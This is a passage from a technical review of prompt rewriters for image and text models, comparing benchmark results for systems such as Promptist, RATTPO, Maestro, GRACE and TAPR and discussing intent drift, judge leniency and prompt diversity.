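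The copying experiment offers some indirect evidence that such mistakes matter. The researchers drew many images from each prompt, so they could tell when a participant's own image was better than the prompt usually produced. After a lucky image, participants tended to keep more of the old prompt and to write a longer one next, though they couldn't have known that luck was involved. They evidently treat the image as feedback on their wording. More successful participants also tended to change their prompts less between attempts. Refining a prompt in small steps works best when small changes in wording have small, readable effects, and a rewriter that varies from run to run weakens the connection between wording and result.

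Jahani and colleagues suggest that poorly matched rewriting, especially when hidden, can make it harder for users to discover useful ways of prompting, but their experiments don't establish this. In the copying task, the verbatim group was already ahead on the first attempt, before anyone had learned anything from the pictures, so at least part of the loss came directly from the rewriter's changes. The two DALL-E 3 groups also wrote prompts of similar length, and both wrote longer prompts than the DALL-E 2 group, so rewriting did not stop people from supplying more detail.

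If hidden rewriting also slowed learning, the gap between the DALL-E 3 groups with and without rewriting should have widened over the ten attempts. The researchers estimated the rate of improvement for DALL-E 2 and verbatim DALL-E 3, but not for the group with rewriting. Scores rose by about 0.0011 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with verbatim DALL-E 3, so people improved roughly twice as fast on the better generator. The researchers also compared first and best attempts in all three groups. Every group improved, with no consistent difference in how much. But a person's best attempt can never be worse than their first, so some of that improvement would appear even if nobody learned anything.

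Running the rewriter group's original prompts verbatim would also separate the two effects. If they scored as well as the verbatim group's prompts, people using the rewriter had learned just as much, and the damage came only from rewriting each prompt. If they scored worse, people had also learned poorer habits from using the rewriter. However, the replays covered only the other two groups' prompts.

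Unlike the systems in the experiments, most chat products keep the conversation history, so a user can ask for the same picture with one change. This could reduce the problem. Some participants made requests like this anyway. One person working on a university logo wrote "on the last post make the book open", but the system had no record of the last post. Average scores dipped on the second attempt in both experiments, and the researchers think such requests may be the reason. A rewriter with access to the conversation could turn this kind of request into a complete prompt, which the user would probably welcome, but it could also rewrite the rest of the scene. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

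## Benchmark tests of image-prompt rewriters

Unlike the DALL-E 3 experiments, benchmark tests of rewriters need few or no people. Researchers take a fixed list of prompts, generate images from the original and rewritten versions, and use a program to score the results. This makes it easy to compare many rewriters on the same prompts. But nobody in the test wanted a particular picture, so the outcome depends on the program's scoring criteria.

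### Two kinds of score

A *preference* reward estimates how much people would like an image. ImageReward, for example, is a model trained on people's judgments of generated images. Aesthetic scores are a simpler measure of how attractive an image is, regardless of the prompt.

A *consistency* reward measures whether the image contains what the prompt describes. In the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), a language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions and a vision model answers them about the image. Some questions depend on others, so an image without a book gets no points for the book being antique.

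In an example from *Maestro*, the user wants a close-up studio picture of an antique book whose cover bears the words "knowledge is power" in thick, flowing gold brushwork. The language model wrote ten questions, such as whether the lettering is gold and whether its brushstrokes look thick. An image that fails only on the brushstrokes gets nine out of ten. Dust motes drifting through a beam of light, which Maestro's first rewrite added to the prompt, would not change that score because none of the questions is about dust.

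One of the ten questions is whether the background is uncluttered and suits a studio. That is a sensible guess from the word "studio", but the same rewrite put a blurred oak bookshelf in the background. Even a consistency score therefore depends partly on how a language model interpreted the prompt.

### Promptist and "trending on artstation"

*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) introduced Promptist, an early trained rewriter that later papers still use for comparison. Its developers collected prompts that people had carefully engineered and paired them with plainer versions, some written by an OpenAI language model. They trained a small language model to turn the plain version into the engineered one. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a prompt, the generator makes an image from it, and a high score makes similar prompts more likely. The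 score combined relevance to the user's input with image quality.

Promptist learned the prompt-writing habits of the people it imitated. In an example from Kim and colleagues, it rewrites "A car drives on a road" by attributing the picture to the painters Greg Rutkowski and Thomas Kinkade and adding "Trending on artstation", a reference to a website where professional artists show their work. Zhan and colleagues explained that such tags suited generators trained on captioned pictures from the web. Adding "highly detailed" might count as translating the request for the generator, but adding two painters' names is a guess about style, and a bad one if the user wanted a photograph.

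Promptist also left things out. Another prompt asked for a Van Gogh-style raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, holding a cane and a garbage bag. Promptist's version kept the clothes, hat and cane and added its usual tags, but left out the garbage bag.

Artists' names have become less popular in prompts, but training on preferences still seems to favour longer prompts. *POET* (2025), short for "Preference Optimization for Enhanced Text-to-Image Generation", trained a rewriter in successive rounds, using data on which prompts had won comparisons. The average rewrite grew steadily longer, and longer rewrites were associated with higher win rates. Length may not have caused the wins, since the rewriter was also improving in other ways. Even so, a developer who trains on wins should expect rewrites to add more and more to the prompt.

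### RATTPO on four rewards

Promptist was trained on a reward fixed in advance. Kim and colleagues designed RATTPO to work without any information about the reward except the scores it returns. In the November 2026 version of their paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rewrites the prompts and SDXL-Turbo, a fast open-weight generator, draws the images. In each round after the first, the language model uses up to 16 of the best and 16 of the worst prompts so far to form hypotheses about what raises the score. When it writes new prompts, it is shown only the eight best. Each request takes 1,600 images, ten for each of 160 prompts. The researchers scored the winning prompt again on ten fresh noise samples so that lucky noise would not inflate the result.

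Four rewards were tested. ImageReward and DSG are described above. LLMGrader is a vision-language model that scores images out of 100 on several qualities, including creativity. ViPer predicts how likely one particular person is to prefer an image. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | ImageReward | DSG (consistency) | LLMGrader | ViPer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.813 | 0.475 | 86.0 | 0.497 |
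| Promptist | 1.092 | 0.552 | 91.9 | 0.533 |
| PAG | 1.018 | 0.508 | 91.8 | 0.567 |
| OPT2I, tuned for DSG | 0.827 | 0.643 | 86.6 | 0.478 |
| Paraphrasing with selection | 1.062 | 0.617 | 90.2 | 0.592 |
| RATTPO | 1.191 | 0.650 | 93.6 | 0.694 |

RATTPO comes first in every column, though OPRO, a similar optimizer, ties with it on LLMGrader when given a handwritten description of the reward. The order of the other methods depends on the reward. Promptist beats simple paraphrasing on ImageReward but falls well below it on consistency. In simple paraphrasing, the language model writes 160 paraphrases and the one with the highest reward is kept. The comparison is a little unfair to Promptist, which got 16 tries instead of 160, but paraphrasing had already reached 0.621 after 80 tries and did not improve after that.

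By contrast, OPT2I, which searches for prompts that satisfy more of the DSG questions, does almost as well as RATTPO on consistency but barely changes the ImageReward score. The test prompts are probably part of the reason. The ImageReward test used sentences of about five words, such as "A bird sits on a branch", and OPT2I stops as soon as a prompt gets full marks for consistency. If the generator can already draw a bird on a branch, OPT2I has nothing to fix. Its instructions also tell the language model to "Favor substitutions and reorderings over additions", which discourages adding the scenery that a preference reward scores highly.

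Whether a rewritten prompt counts as "better" depends on the reward used to score it. For a prompt about a vintage camera between two teacups in a greenhouse, RATTPO's hypothesis under ImageReward was to specify the lighting and depth of focus. Under DSG, it was to specify exactly where the camera sits between the cups. Specifying the position supports a detail in the user's prompt. The lighting and focus changes may please the user, but they follow the average taste of the people whose judgments trained ImageReward.

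Paraphrasing achieved about four fifths of RATTPO's gain on consistency, two thirds on ImageReward and half on ViPer. This suggests that getting the requested things into the picture depends largely on finding words the generator handles well, while pleasing a particular person takes more guesswork about content. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the instruction for paraphrases allowed up to 70 words and asked for prompts that score higher, so the paraphrases could also add detail.

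The gains are also probably larger than an ordinary user would see. For the consistency test, Kim and colleagues kept only the 64 of 185 prompts on which SDXL-Turbo did worst. When they had a different vision model answer the same DSG questions, the improvement shrank from 0.175 to 0.131, so roughly a quarter of it seems to have depended on the choice of vision model.

### How a rewriter scores zero for drift

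Kim and colleagues also tested other rewriters with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge model that detected no drift in RATTPO's prompts. It checked five elements for drift. Below, "short" refers to the five-word prompts and "hard" to the 64 prompts from the consistency test.

| Element | Promptist, short | Promptist, hard | PAG, hard | RATTPO, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.0% | 7.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
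| Entity (object or character) | 0.0% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| Attribute | 0.0% | 14.1% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Count | 0.0% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Relation | 4.7% | 12.5% | 31.3% | 0.0% |

The difference between RATTPO and the trained rewriters on hard prompts is informative. With only 64 prompts in a set, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, but even 5% would be a good result.

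Promptist's style drift on short prompts (top left cell) is surprisingly 0.0%, even though it turned a car on a road into a picture by Rutkowski and Kinkade. If the original prompt names no style, the judge is instructed to mark style as "not applicable", and the researchers count that as no drift. A rewriter can therefore add any style to a prompt that didn't mention one without raising its style drift score. RATTPO's Mediterranean road counts as no style drift for the same reason.

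A shorter prompt contains less for a rewrite to contradict, so this kind of judge is most lenient with underspecified prompts, which give a rewriter the most room. Kim and colleagues claim that RATTPO does not obtain its gain by changing what the prompt depicts, which is a narrower claim than "no drift". Their evidence supports this for elements stated in the prompt.

The instructions may also lead the judge to miss some omissions. Their definitions count a removed object as drift, but under a closing rule the judge should answer "yes" only if the new prompt contradicts or incompatibly changes something, and "no" if it merely leaves it underspecified. A judge following that rule could answer "no" for Promptist's missing garbage bag, even though it is drift by definition.

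RATTPO kept the garbage bag and made it large and black. It also wrote "A whimsical raccoon gentleman" and set him against a restless, starry night. Google's rewriter for Imagen had also described its raccoons as whimsical when given a very similar request. Two different language models added the same unrequested word, which suggests a shared tendency, though two examples are weak evidence.

Judges can be designed to count additions. *WeFair* (2026), which uses a user's history to rewrite searches on a short-video service, reports unsupported additions separately from intent drift. In its example, someone who has recently been watching eating videos searches for "crepe cake". Adding "eating videos" is correct. Adding "how to make" has some support in older history but changes the task, so it counts as drift. Adding "dairy-free" has no support, so it counts as a hallucination. Leaving the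 query unchanged avoids both errors but still fails if the search needed rewriting.

An image rewriter usually has no history to draw on, so by this standard nearly every detail it adds would be unsupported, including those the user welcomes. Counting these details would give an upper limit on unwanted additions, and the zero from Kim and colleagues' judge is a lower limit.

### Rewriters with a check on the result

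Several designs try to keep the rewriter faithful to the user's request. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) describes a rewriter trained in two stages, like Promptist, but rewarded for consistency with the user's prompt. Its reward model compares the image with that prompt on 24 points, including counting, materials, pronouns and negation. A rewriter that dropped one of four requested dogs would lose reward even if the image were beautiful.

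Negation is the only point on the list where an addition is clearly harmful, because the user has named something to leave out, as in a request for beef noodles with "no scallions." For other requests, the training examples encourage expansion. According to the supplement to *PromptEnhancer*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rewritten prompts for 485,119 examples under a list of constraints. One constraint is to keep the subject and its attributes. Another is to assume photography when the user names no style, and a third is not to assume a photo unless the user specifies one. The last two conflict, so the rewriter presumably learned some compromise between them.

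One published rewrite starts from a request in Chinese for four monkey stickers, with an expression and a caption for each. The rewriter keeps all four captions and ends with labelled entries for background (pastel colours), shot (medium), style (cartoon illustration), lighting (even and frontal) and composition (a grid). Most of this suits stickers, but a template with an entry for lighting leads the rewriter to specify lighting whether or not the user cares about it.

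Maestro, a system from Google, turns the user's prompt into yes-or-no questions once, at the start. After every revision, a language model checks whether the new *prompt* still satisfies each question and repairs only the parts that don't. This is meant to catch the "fixes" that models propose for fantastical requests. One such request was for square red apples on a tree with circular leaves. When the first image showed ordinary apples, the critic explained that apples are naturally round but still suggested apples "carved into cuboid shapes" and leaves like coins, as the user wanted.

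*Maestro* reports consistency scores on two sets of prompts that Imagen 3 had never drawn perfectly in eight attempts:

| Method | Hard PartiPrompts | DSG-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| One rewrite by Gemini | 0.855 | 0.815 |
| Promptist | 0.873 | 0.849 |
| OPT2I | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Maestro | 0.921 | 0.882 |

In this test, Promptist beat a plain rewrite by a language model, but in Kim and colleagues' test it lost to paraphrasing. The tests used different image generators and allowed different numbers of tries per method, so neither ranking will necessarily hold for a new product.

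Maestro's checking step made little difference to overall preference. A judge model compared Maestro's images with those from the original prompt ten times per prompt and favoured Maestro by an average margin of 5.88 with the check and 5.84 without it. Consistency improved more, and the full system had a modest edge in a direct comparison of the two versions. This is about what one would expect from a step that protects only the stated intent. Three colleagues of the researchers also compared Maestro's images with another optimizer's, but not with those from the original prompt, so their votes don't show whether rewriting was worthwhile.

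Checking the text alone also can't catch a description that reads well but produces a bad image. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) argues that rewriters working only with text often invent details that are physically or visually impossible. Its method generates an image from the rewritten prompt, looks for errors, and accepts a correction only if a second image fixes the problem while still following the original request.

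### Putting the drift back in

The best measurement of the harm done by additions to a prompt comes from *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, which trains image models with a method called Hindsight Twins. If a user asks for "four brown monkeys" and the image model draws three, a vision-language model acting as a critic detects the mistake and writes a better prompt. The image model then learns to produce from the user's prompt what it would have produced from the critic's.

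The user's prompt already says "four", so the critic has nothing to correct and instead adds detail, describing a family of four monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. In the researchers' runs, the critic typically expanded ten words to between 22 and 25, and added unrequested setting or lighting in 59% to 74% of revisions.

The researchers separate the useful part from the rest with some arithmetic. Let *U*₄ be the user's prompt and *U*₃ the same prompt with "three". Let *C*₄ be the critic's scene and *C*₃ the same scene with three monkeys. Write *v*(*p*) for the direction in which the model would change a noisy, half-finished image under prompt *p*. Then the lesson the model receives is

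*v*(*C*₄) − *v*(*U*₄) = [*v*(*C*₄) − *v*(*C*₃)] − [*v*(*U*₄) − *v*(*U*₃)] + [*v*(*C*₃) − *v*(*U*₃)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing "three" to "four" in the critic's words, and the second is the effect of the same change in the user's words. The second is subtracted, so the two largely cancel, leaving mostly the third bracket. That bracket is the rewrite drift, the difference between two descriptions of the same faulty picture, one in the user's words and one with the log and the sunset. At the noisy stage where an image's layout forms, only 5.7% of the lesson's strength pointed towards the fix.

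Hindsight Twins trains on the first bracket alone. To measure how much harm the third bracket does, the researchers added it back in increasing amounts, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They ran the test with their ordinary critic and with one they had told to put a warm sunset in every scene. "Alignment" is a score out of 100 for whether the image contains what the prompt asked for.

| Drift added back | Alignment, ordinary critic | Alignment, sunset critic | Images showing a sunset, sunset critic |
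|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 19.6 | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| None | 30.7 | 30.2 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 95.4% |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 23.6 | 99.5% |
| 2.0 | 26.5 | 16.0 | 99.6% |

In the row for 0.5, the alignment score rose from 19.6 to 28.2, but 95% of the pictures had a sunset nobody asked for. The researchers note that the score does not penalize unrequested lighting, so a developer who watched only the score would call the training a success. The researchers detected the sunsets only because they had decided in advance to look for them.

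The sunset critic is a deliberate exaggeration, but the effect also appeared without it. In one run with the ordinary critic, warm light appeared in 4.5% of the revisions and 25.9% of the images. Larger amounts of drift also lowered alignment, so additions can eventually displace what the user asked for.

This drift happens during training. In one respect, that is worse for users than drift in a live rewriter, because once the generator has learned it, sending the original prompt verbatim no longer avoids it.

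Telling the critic to keep its revisions short did not solve the problem. Hindsight Twins' alignment fell from about 31 to 27 under the milder of two length limits and to 25 under the stricter one. A simpler training method still learned the sunset from a critic under the milder limit. The fuller scene evidently helps the model learn the correction, as long as the scene itself is then subtracted.

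### Does expansion narrow the range of images?

A user who types a short prompt and asks for several images may want different ideas. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) tested how prompt length affects the variety of images. The researchers took long prompts, cut each to its first sentence or first three sentences, and generated six images from every version. They measured variety with the Vendi Score, which roughly counts the distinct images, from one if all six are alike to six if they have nothing in common. Longer prompts gave lower scores for every generator they tried.

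Each detail in a prompt rules out some pictures, so a long prompt leaves the generator fewer choices. In terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, *H*(image | long prompt) ≤ *H*(image | short prompt). This inequality holds on average, not for every possible detail, but it is consistent with the measurements.

Short prompts don't guarantee variety either. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, report that recent generators often produce overly similar images from a fixed prompt, because the overall look settles very early in the generation process whatever the random starting noise. A rewriter could help by expanding the prompt differently for each image. Each expansion narrows the range of possible images, but the full set could be more varied than what the generator would produce on its own.

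That depends on how much the expansions vary. A prompt optimizer such as RATTPO returns only the prompt that scores best, so every image of the car gets the lavender fields. Imagen does better by rewriting the prompt separately for each image, although the example of the whimsical raccoons showed that this approach has limits.

*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) presents PAG, a rewriter trained to produce varied prompts. On two sets of prompts, the average distance between its images was 0.21 and 0.20, against 0.19 and 0.17 for Promptist. PAG also scored higher on the reward it was trained for, so high reward and variety are compatible. But the comparison doesn't include unrewritten prompts, so it can't show whether any of these rewriters made images more varied than leaving the prompt alone.

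A different system, also called *POET* (2025), generates a batch of images, identifies what they have in common, and expands the prompt to vary those features. For example, if every doctor is indoors, it might vary the setting. Its designers acknowledge that unchecked expansion can produce images that no longer resemble the request, so the system chooses expansions by adding a score for variety to a score for similarity to the original prompt. The weight on the similarity score controls how far the system may drift from the request, and no formula can determine how much drift a given user wants.

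### What recent generators still gain

*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) found that better generators benefit less from rewriting, at least on prompts that require reasoning. Weaker generators, such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-Krea-dev, gained more than 20 points when a language model rewrote the prompt. For Nano Banana and GPT-Image, the effect was marginal or negative.

The researchers attribute this to the stronger models' own reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that both systems rewrite prompts internally, so the extra rewriter may just have been a second one, which would give the models' reasoning less credit. Under either explanation, the extra rewriter was not worth adding.

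Some failures persisted regardless of wording. When a prompt called for a car with square wheels, the generator drew round ones even though the rewritten prompt explicitly specified square wheels.

In *Generation Navigator*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate system on newer generators. The system rewrites the prompt, examines the resulting image, and then stops, edits the image or starts again. Accuracy on a reasoning benchmark rose from 57.7% to 79.1% with the open-weight FLUX.2-Klein-9B, and from 49.7% to 74.8% with the weaker 4B version. Editing and second attempts contributed to these gains, so the gains are an upper limit on the effect of rewriting. The full system took about 52 seconds per image in a timing test.

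On GenEval, whose prompts are phrases like "a photo of a cat and a dog", two versions of the same system did worse than sending the prompt once and keeping the result. One followed handwritten rules and the other imitated examples, mostly of hard prompts. Neither had learned when no change was needed. A third version, trained with penalties for unnecessary steps and for making a good image worse, made up the loss. This gives some support to the Boogu Team's view that a good rewriter leaves clear prompts unchanged, and suggests that rewriters have to be trained to do so.

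*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) shows that an image-editing product's ability to answer questions can depend on its hidden prompt rewriter. The researchers gave models pictures containing a question and an empty answer box. Two of Alibaba's commercial models, Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro and Wan2.6-Image, have built-in prompt rewriting that can be switched off. With it off, both left the box empty every time. With it on, Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro scored 60% to 100% and Wan2.6-Image scored 30% to 100%, depending on the type of question. In tests of four open models, accuracy on factual and arithmetic questions dropped to zero when the researchers deleted the answer from the rewritten prompt, because the rewriter had worked out the answer and the image model had only drawn it.

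That isn't drift, because the user wanted the box filled in. It is like working out 7 × 8 before drawing the answer, and here the product is useless without it. The researchers could run this comparison only because Alibaba lets users switch rewriting off. They report that a language model handles every request to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and to Google's Nano-Banana-2.1 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so those models can't be tested on unrewritten prompts.

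## Benchmark tests of text-prompt rewriters and optimizers

Tests of text prompts can use tasks that have a correct answer, which image requests usually lack. If a prompt asks a model to solve an arithmetic problem or sort questions by type, a program can check the output against an answer key. Much of the favourable evidence on rewriting text prompts comes from such tests, but it covers two different activities.

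Some optimizers use examples with known answers to tune a single reusable prompt for a task that a developer will run thousands of times. Anthropic's prompt improver also works on reusable prompts. Other rewriters change one user's request just before a model carries it out, when there is no reference answer for that request.

### Tuning a reusable prompt

GRACE, an optimizer that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *No Loss, No Gain*, uses two language models. DeepSeek-V3 performs the task and DeepSeek-R1 edits the prompt. The developer supplies a starting prompt and two sets of labelled examples, one for training and one for validation. The loop runs as follows:

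1. The task model answers the training examples using the current prompt, and a program separates right answers from wrong ones.
2. The editor sees three right answers and three wrong ones. It writes a new prompt meant to fix the errors while keeping whatever made the right answers right.
3. The task model tries the new prompt on the validation examples.
4. If the score rises, the new prompt replaces the old one. Otherwise GRACE discards it.
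5. The loop repeats up to 80 times. After five rejections in a row, the editor shortens the prompt by merging repeated points and turning narrow rules into general ones, and the loop continues from there.

The right answers in step 2 protect what already works, because an editor that sees only mistakes tends to overcorrect. When Shi and colleagues cut the share of right answers to one in six, the prompt improved early and then mostly stalled. With five in six, it improved more steadily but slowly.

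They also traced one run on a task where the model decides whether one statement supports another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Step | Change to the prompt | Validation score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting prompt, which names the three labels | 89.3 | |
| 1 | Adds attention to explicit statements, the speaker's perspective and pronouns | 91.1 | Kept |
| 2 | Explains the labels; separates facts, hypotheticals and opinions | 92.9 | Kept |
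| 3 | Adds implications, such as those of conditional clauses | 94.6 | Kept |
| 4 | Adds rules for resolving references and recognizing opinions | 92.9 | Rejected |
| 5 | Tries other rules for beliefs, conditionals and references | 91.1 | Rejected |
| 9 | Shortens the prompt | 94.6 | Used as the new starting point |
| 13 | Covers beliefs and hypotheticals in general terms | 96.4 | Kept |

Every score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 56, so the first three edits probably each added one correct answer.

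Steps 4 and 5 are examples of overfitting, in which a prompt picks up rules that suit the examples the editor has just seen but don't help with others. Testing on the validation set revealed the problem. But an optimizer can also overfit the validation set, since some of 80 candidates will get an extra answer right by luck. Shi and colleagues therefore measured final performance on a third set of examples. They reported the best score on that set among the prompts that had done best in validation, so luck could still have raised the result slightly.

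On the third set, scores rose from 66.2 to 94.2 for sorting questions by type and from 64.2 to 95.7 for telling subjective from objective sentences. The score on medical exam questions rose only from 84.75 to 86.5. The sorting tasks probably improved more because they depend on labelling conventions that can be inferred from the examples but are missing from the starting prompt. Medical questions depend more on knowledge, which is harder to add by editing a prompt.

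### Why those gains say little about a single request

GRACE searches for the prompt with the highest total score on a set of example questions, where each score measures how well the model's answer matches the known answer. The known answers contain much of what the developer wants but didn't put in the prompt. For example, a known answer can show that the developer wants "How tall was Lincoln?" filed under numbers, not people. A rewriter given "write a toast for my sister's wedding" has no known answer to learn from.

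*AfterVibe* (2026) describes a method for improving written specifications of code changes that someone has already made. A coding agent that hasn't seen the real change tries to reproduce it from the specification alone. If the result behaves differently, a language model compares the two, identifies what the specification left open, and rewrites the specification. The method keeps the best-scoring version. The rewriter can add a missing requirement with confidence because it has the finished code, which doesn't exist yet when someone asks for a new program.

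An optimizer will accept a prompt edit that corrects three answers and makes two others wrong. That net gain suits a developer who is responsible for all five answers, but if each answer goes to a different user, two users are worse off. A developer can also test a reusable prompt before anyone depends on it, whereas a bad rewrite of a single request affects the user immediately.

### TAPR and its reward

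*Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) introduced a rewriter for individual chat requests, trained on data about which answers people preferred. PRewrite (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter that produced one best prompt per dataset. In *TAPR*, Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) extended PRewrite's approach and tested it on both reusable instructions and single requests.

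TAPR, short for Task-Aware Prompt Rewriter, is a small language model, either Phi-4-mini or Llama 3.2 3B. During training it receives a bare instruction, such as "Answer the question", and writes four new versions. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, does the task with each version. Reinforcement learning then favours the versions that earned more reward than the others. The reward is

*R* = α*T*(*y*, *y*\*) + β*Q*(*p̃*)

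Here *y* is the larger model's answer, *y*\* is the known answer and *p̃* is the rewritten prompt. *T* scores the answer. Judge models assign *Q*, a rating from 0 to 5, based on whether the rewritten prompt keeps the original meaning and follows common advice on writing prompts. The two parts have equal weight.

The rewriter is told to rephrase and/or add "specific requirements", but also, "Don't add details that change the meaning of the instruction." These instructions are in tension, because a new requirement usually changes the meaning at least a little. The most successful rewrite of "Answer the question" asked for a paragraph of about 50 to 75 words or three to five bullet points, with supporting evidence. One of the test questions is who the first president of the United States was, and many people would want only the name. The judge is told to ignore extra detail, so it did not penalize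 the added length.

The results for reusable instructions were mixed:

| Task | Original instruction | Phi, untrained | Phi, trained | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (trivia), % | 56.3 | 48.8 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 62.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions with context), % | 53.2 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic), % | 82.4 | 11.9 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 |
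| News summaries, out of 5 | 3.37 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 3.44 |
| Scientific summaries, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 3.71 | 3.75 | 3.11 |

The trained rewriters beat the original instruction by about three to six points on questions. The gains on arithmetic are small and could be chance, since each setting had only one training run and one test of 1,000 problems. On summaries, training made Llama a worse rewriter, and for scientific papers its prompt did slightly worse than "Summarize the text". Llama's prompt specified three to five sentences, and Savolainen and colleagues suggest that over-specified prompts like it required a format that the reference summaries didn't have.

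The score of 11.9% came from drift. Untrained Phi expanded the original arithmetic instruction, the single word "SOLUTION", into a request for a Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list. In another run, a trained rewriter replaced "Summarize the text" with a request for a family-friendly joke, and the larger model told jokes instead of summarizing the articles. Both rewriters had been instructed not to change the meaning. The researchers noticed at once because they had reference answers and the same bad prompt affected every example.

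When the researchers removed *Q* from the reward, the trained rewriter left its instructions almost unchanged and scored 57.2% on trivia. So most of the elaboration came from *Q*, which rewarded prompts that looked well engineered, and little came from the reward for correct answers. The researchers caution that much of the increase in reward during training may come from satisfying *Q*'s criteria rather than from better answers. A rewriter can therefore overfit to a judge's criteria for a good prompt as well as to a set of examples.

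TAPR also tests fairly directly whether the gains carry over to single requests. In an appendix, Savolainen and colleagues trained rewriters to change each question along with its instruction. They tested three small models on trivia and arithmetic before training, after training, and in a version that chose among several rewrites. Of the 18 scores, 16 were lower than the score for the untouched prompt. Trained Phi scored 59.2% on trivia with one reusable instruction, but 54.0% when it rewrote every question. On arithmetic, its score fell from 83.6% to 77.6%.

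The researchers suspect that rewriting lost information, although they tried to keep the original prompt in the text given to the larger model. They expect a more capable rewriter might do better, which is plausible because all three rewriters were small. Even this test had an answer key, so it measured only whether the answers stayed correct, not whether they were in a form the user wanted.

### Which models still benefit

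A rewriter may also help by organizing requirements that the prompt already contains. Anand and Chattaraj (*Instruction Stacking Collapse*, 2026) gave models between 1 and 20 instructions at once, such as "use at most 50 words", "output valid JSON" (a data format) or "include a heading called Assumptions". Programs checked each response against each instruction. The three main models each complied about 96% of the time when given one instruction, but their rates were much lower and differed widely when given twenty.

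The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 restructure each list in a single step. It grouped related instructions, merged overlapping ones, noted which should take priority in a conflict, and produced a numbered checklist. Its prompt included the instruction "Do NOT add or remove constraints."

| Model | Instructions followed out of 20, original list | Change from restructuring, lists of 8 to 20 | 95% interval |
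|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | −1.2 points | −4.7 to +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | +3.3 points | +1.2 to +5.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | +11.0 points | +7.9 to +14.5 |

Padding the list with extra text, or sorting it by category without rewriting, barely helped the two weaker models, so the gain seems to come from the rewriting. With twenty instructions, sorting lowered Sonnet's rate from 62.7% to 50.1%.

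A smaller test with nine models from three companies had similar results. Each company's smallest model gained six to nine points, while results for the largest models ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of four. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that strong models already work out the structure of a long list as they read it. If so, this kind of rewriting will matter less as models improve, though products often use small models because they are cheaper and faster.

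Rewriting can still help a stronger model when the starting prompt is poor. When Savolainen and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o mini, a trained rewriter raised GPT-4o mini's arithmetic score from 77.6% to 86.4%. The lower score came from the one-word prompt "SOLUTION", which few people would use.

Restructuring a list mostly puts the user's own requirements into a new form, except when those requirements conflict. The random lists sometimes contained impossible combinations, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. The restructuring step then had to prioritize one instruction with no information about which mattered more to the user. Anand and Chattaraj propose that a later version drop one of the two and tell the caller, who could then at least object.

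Their figures also don't measure whether the responses were good. The researchers acknowledge that the programs check the letter of an instruction, not its intent. Even after restructuring, GPT-5-mini missed about two thirds of the instructions in the longest lists. The test didn't include a prompt that a competent person had organized by hand.

### Narrower prompts and steadier answers

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied how wording affects answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, which made 132,000 prompts including the originals. The variants included paraphrases, irrelevant background, changes of tone, vaguer wording and typing errors. A second model answered every prompt, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100.

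The scores of instructions with higher averages also varied less between variants. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but the scoring scale probably explains some of it, because scores that average close to 100 have little room to vary. Easy tasks may also get good answers however people word them. The researchers found that the high-scoring, stable instructions contained more technical vocabulary and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast".

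They then built a rewriter that adds both to a request and tested it on six kinds of samples, with 2,000 of each. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of the judge's scores.

| Kind of request | Score, original prompt | Score, rewritten prompt | Spread, original | Spread, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
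| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Answers became more consistent in every category, but consistent answers can still differ from what the user asked for. In the researchers' example, the user asks for a Python function to sort a list, and the rewritten prompt specifies a particular method, QuickSort. The researchers present this as an improvement because the original prompt allowed anything from Python's built-in sorting to a slow method called bubble sort. But most Python programmers would use the built-in sorting, and the rewritten prompt steers the model away from it.

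The paper does not report whether the judge compared answers against the original prompt or the rewritten one, so the six-point gain for code is weak evidence that users got more of what they asked for.

Some of the gain in mathematics may come from the rewriter solving part of the problem, which helps if its method is right. For a puzzle about finding the highest mountain without built-in functions, the rewritten prompt named the variables, gave one a starting value and told the model to loop through the list.

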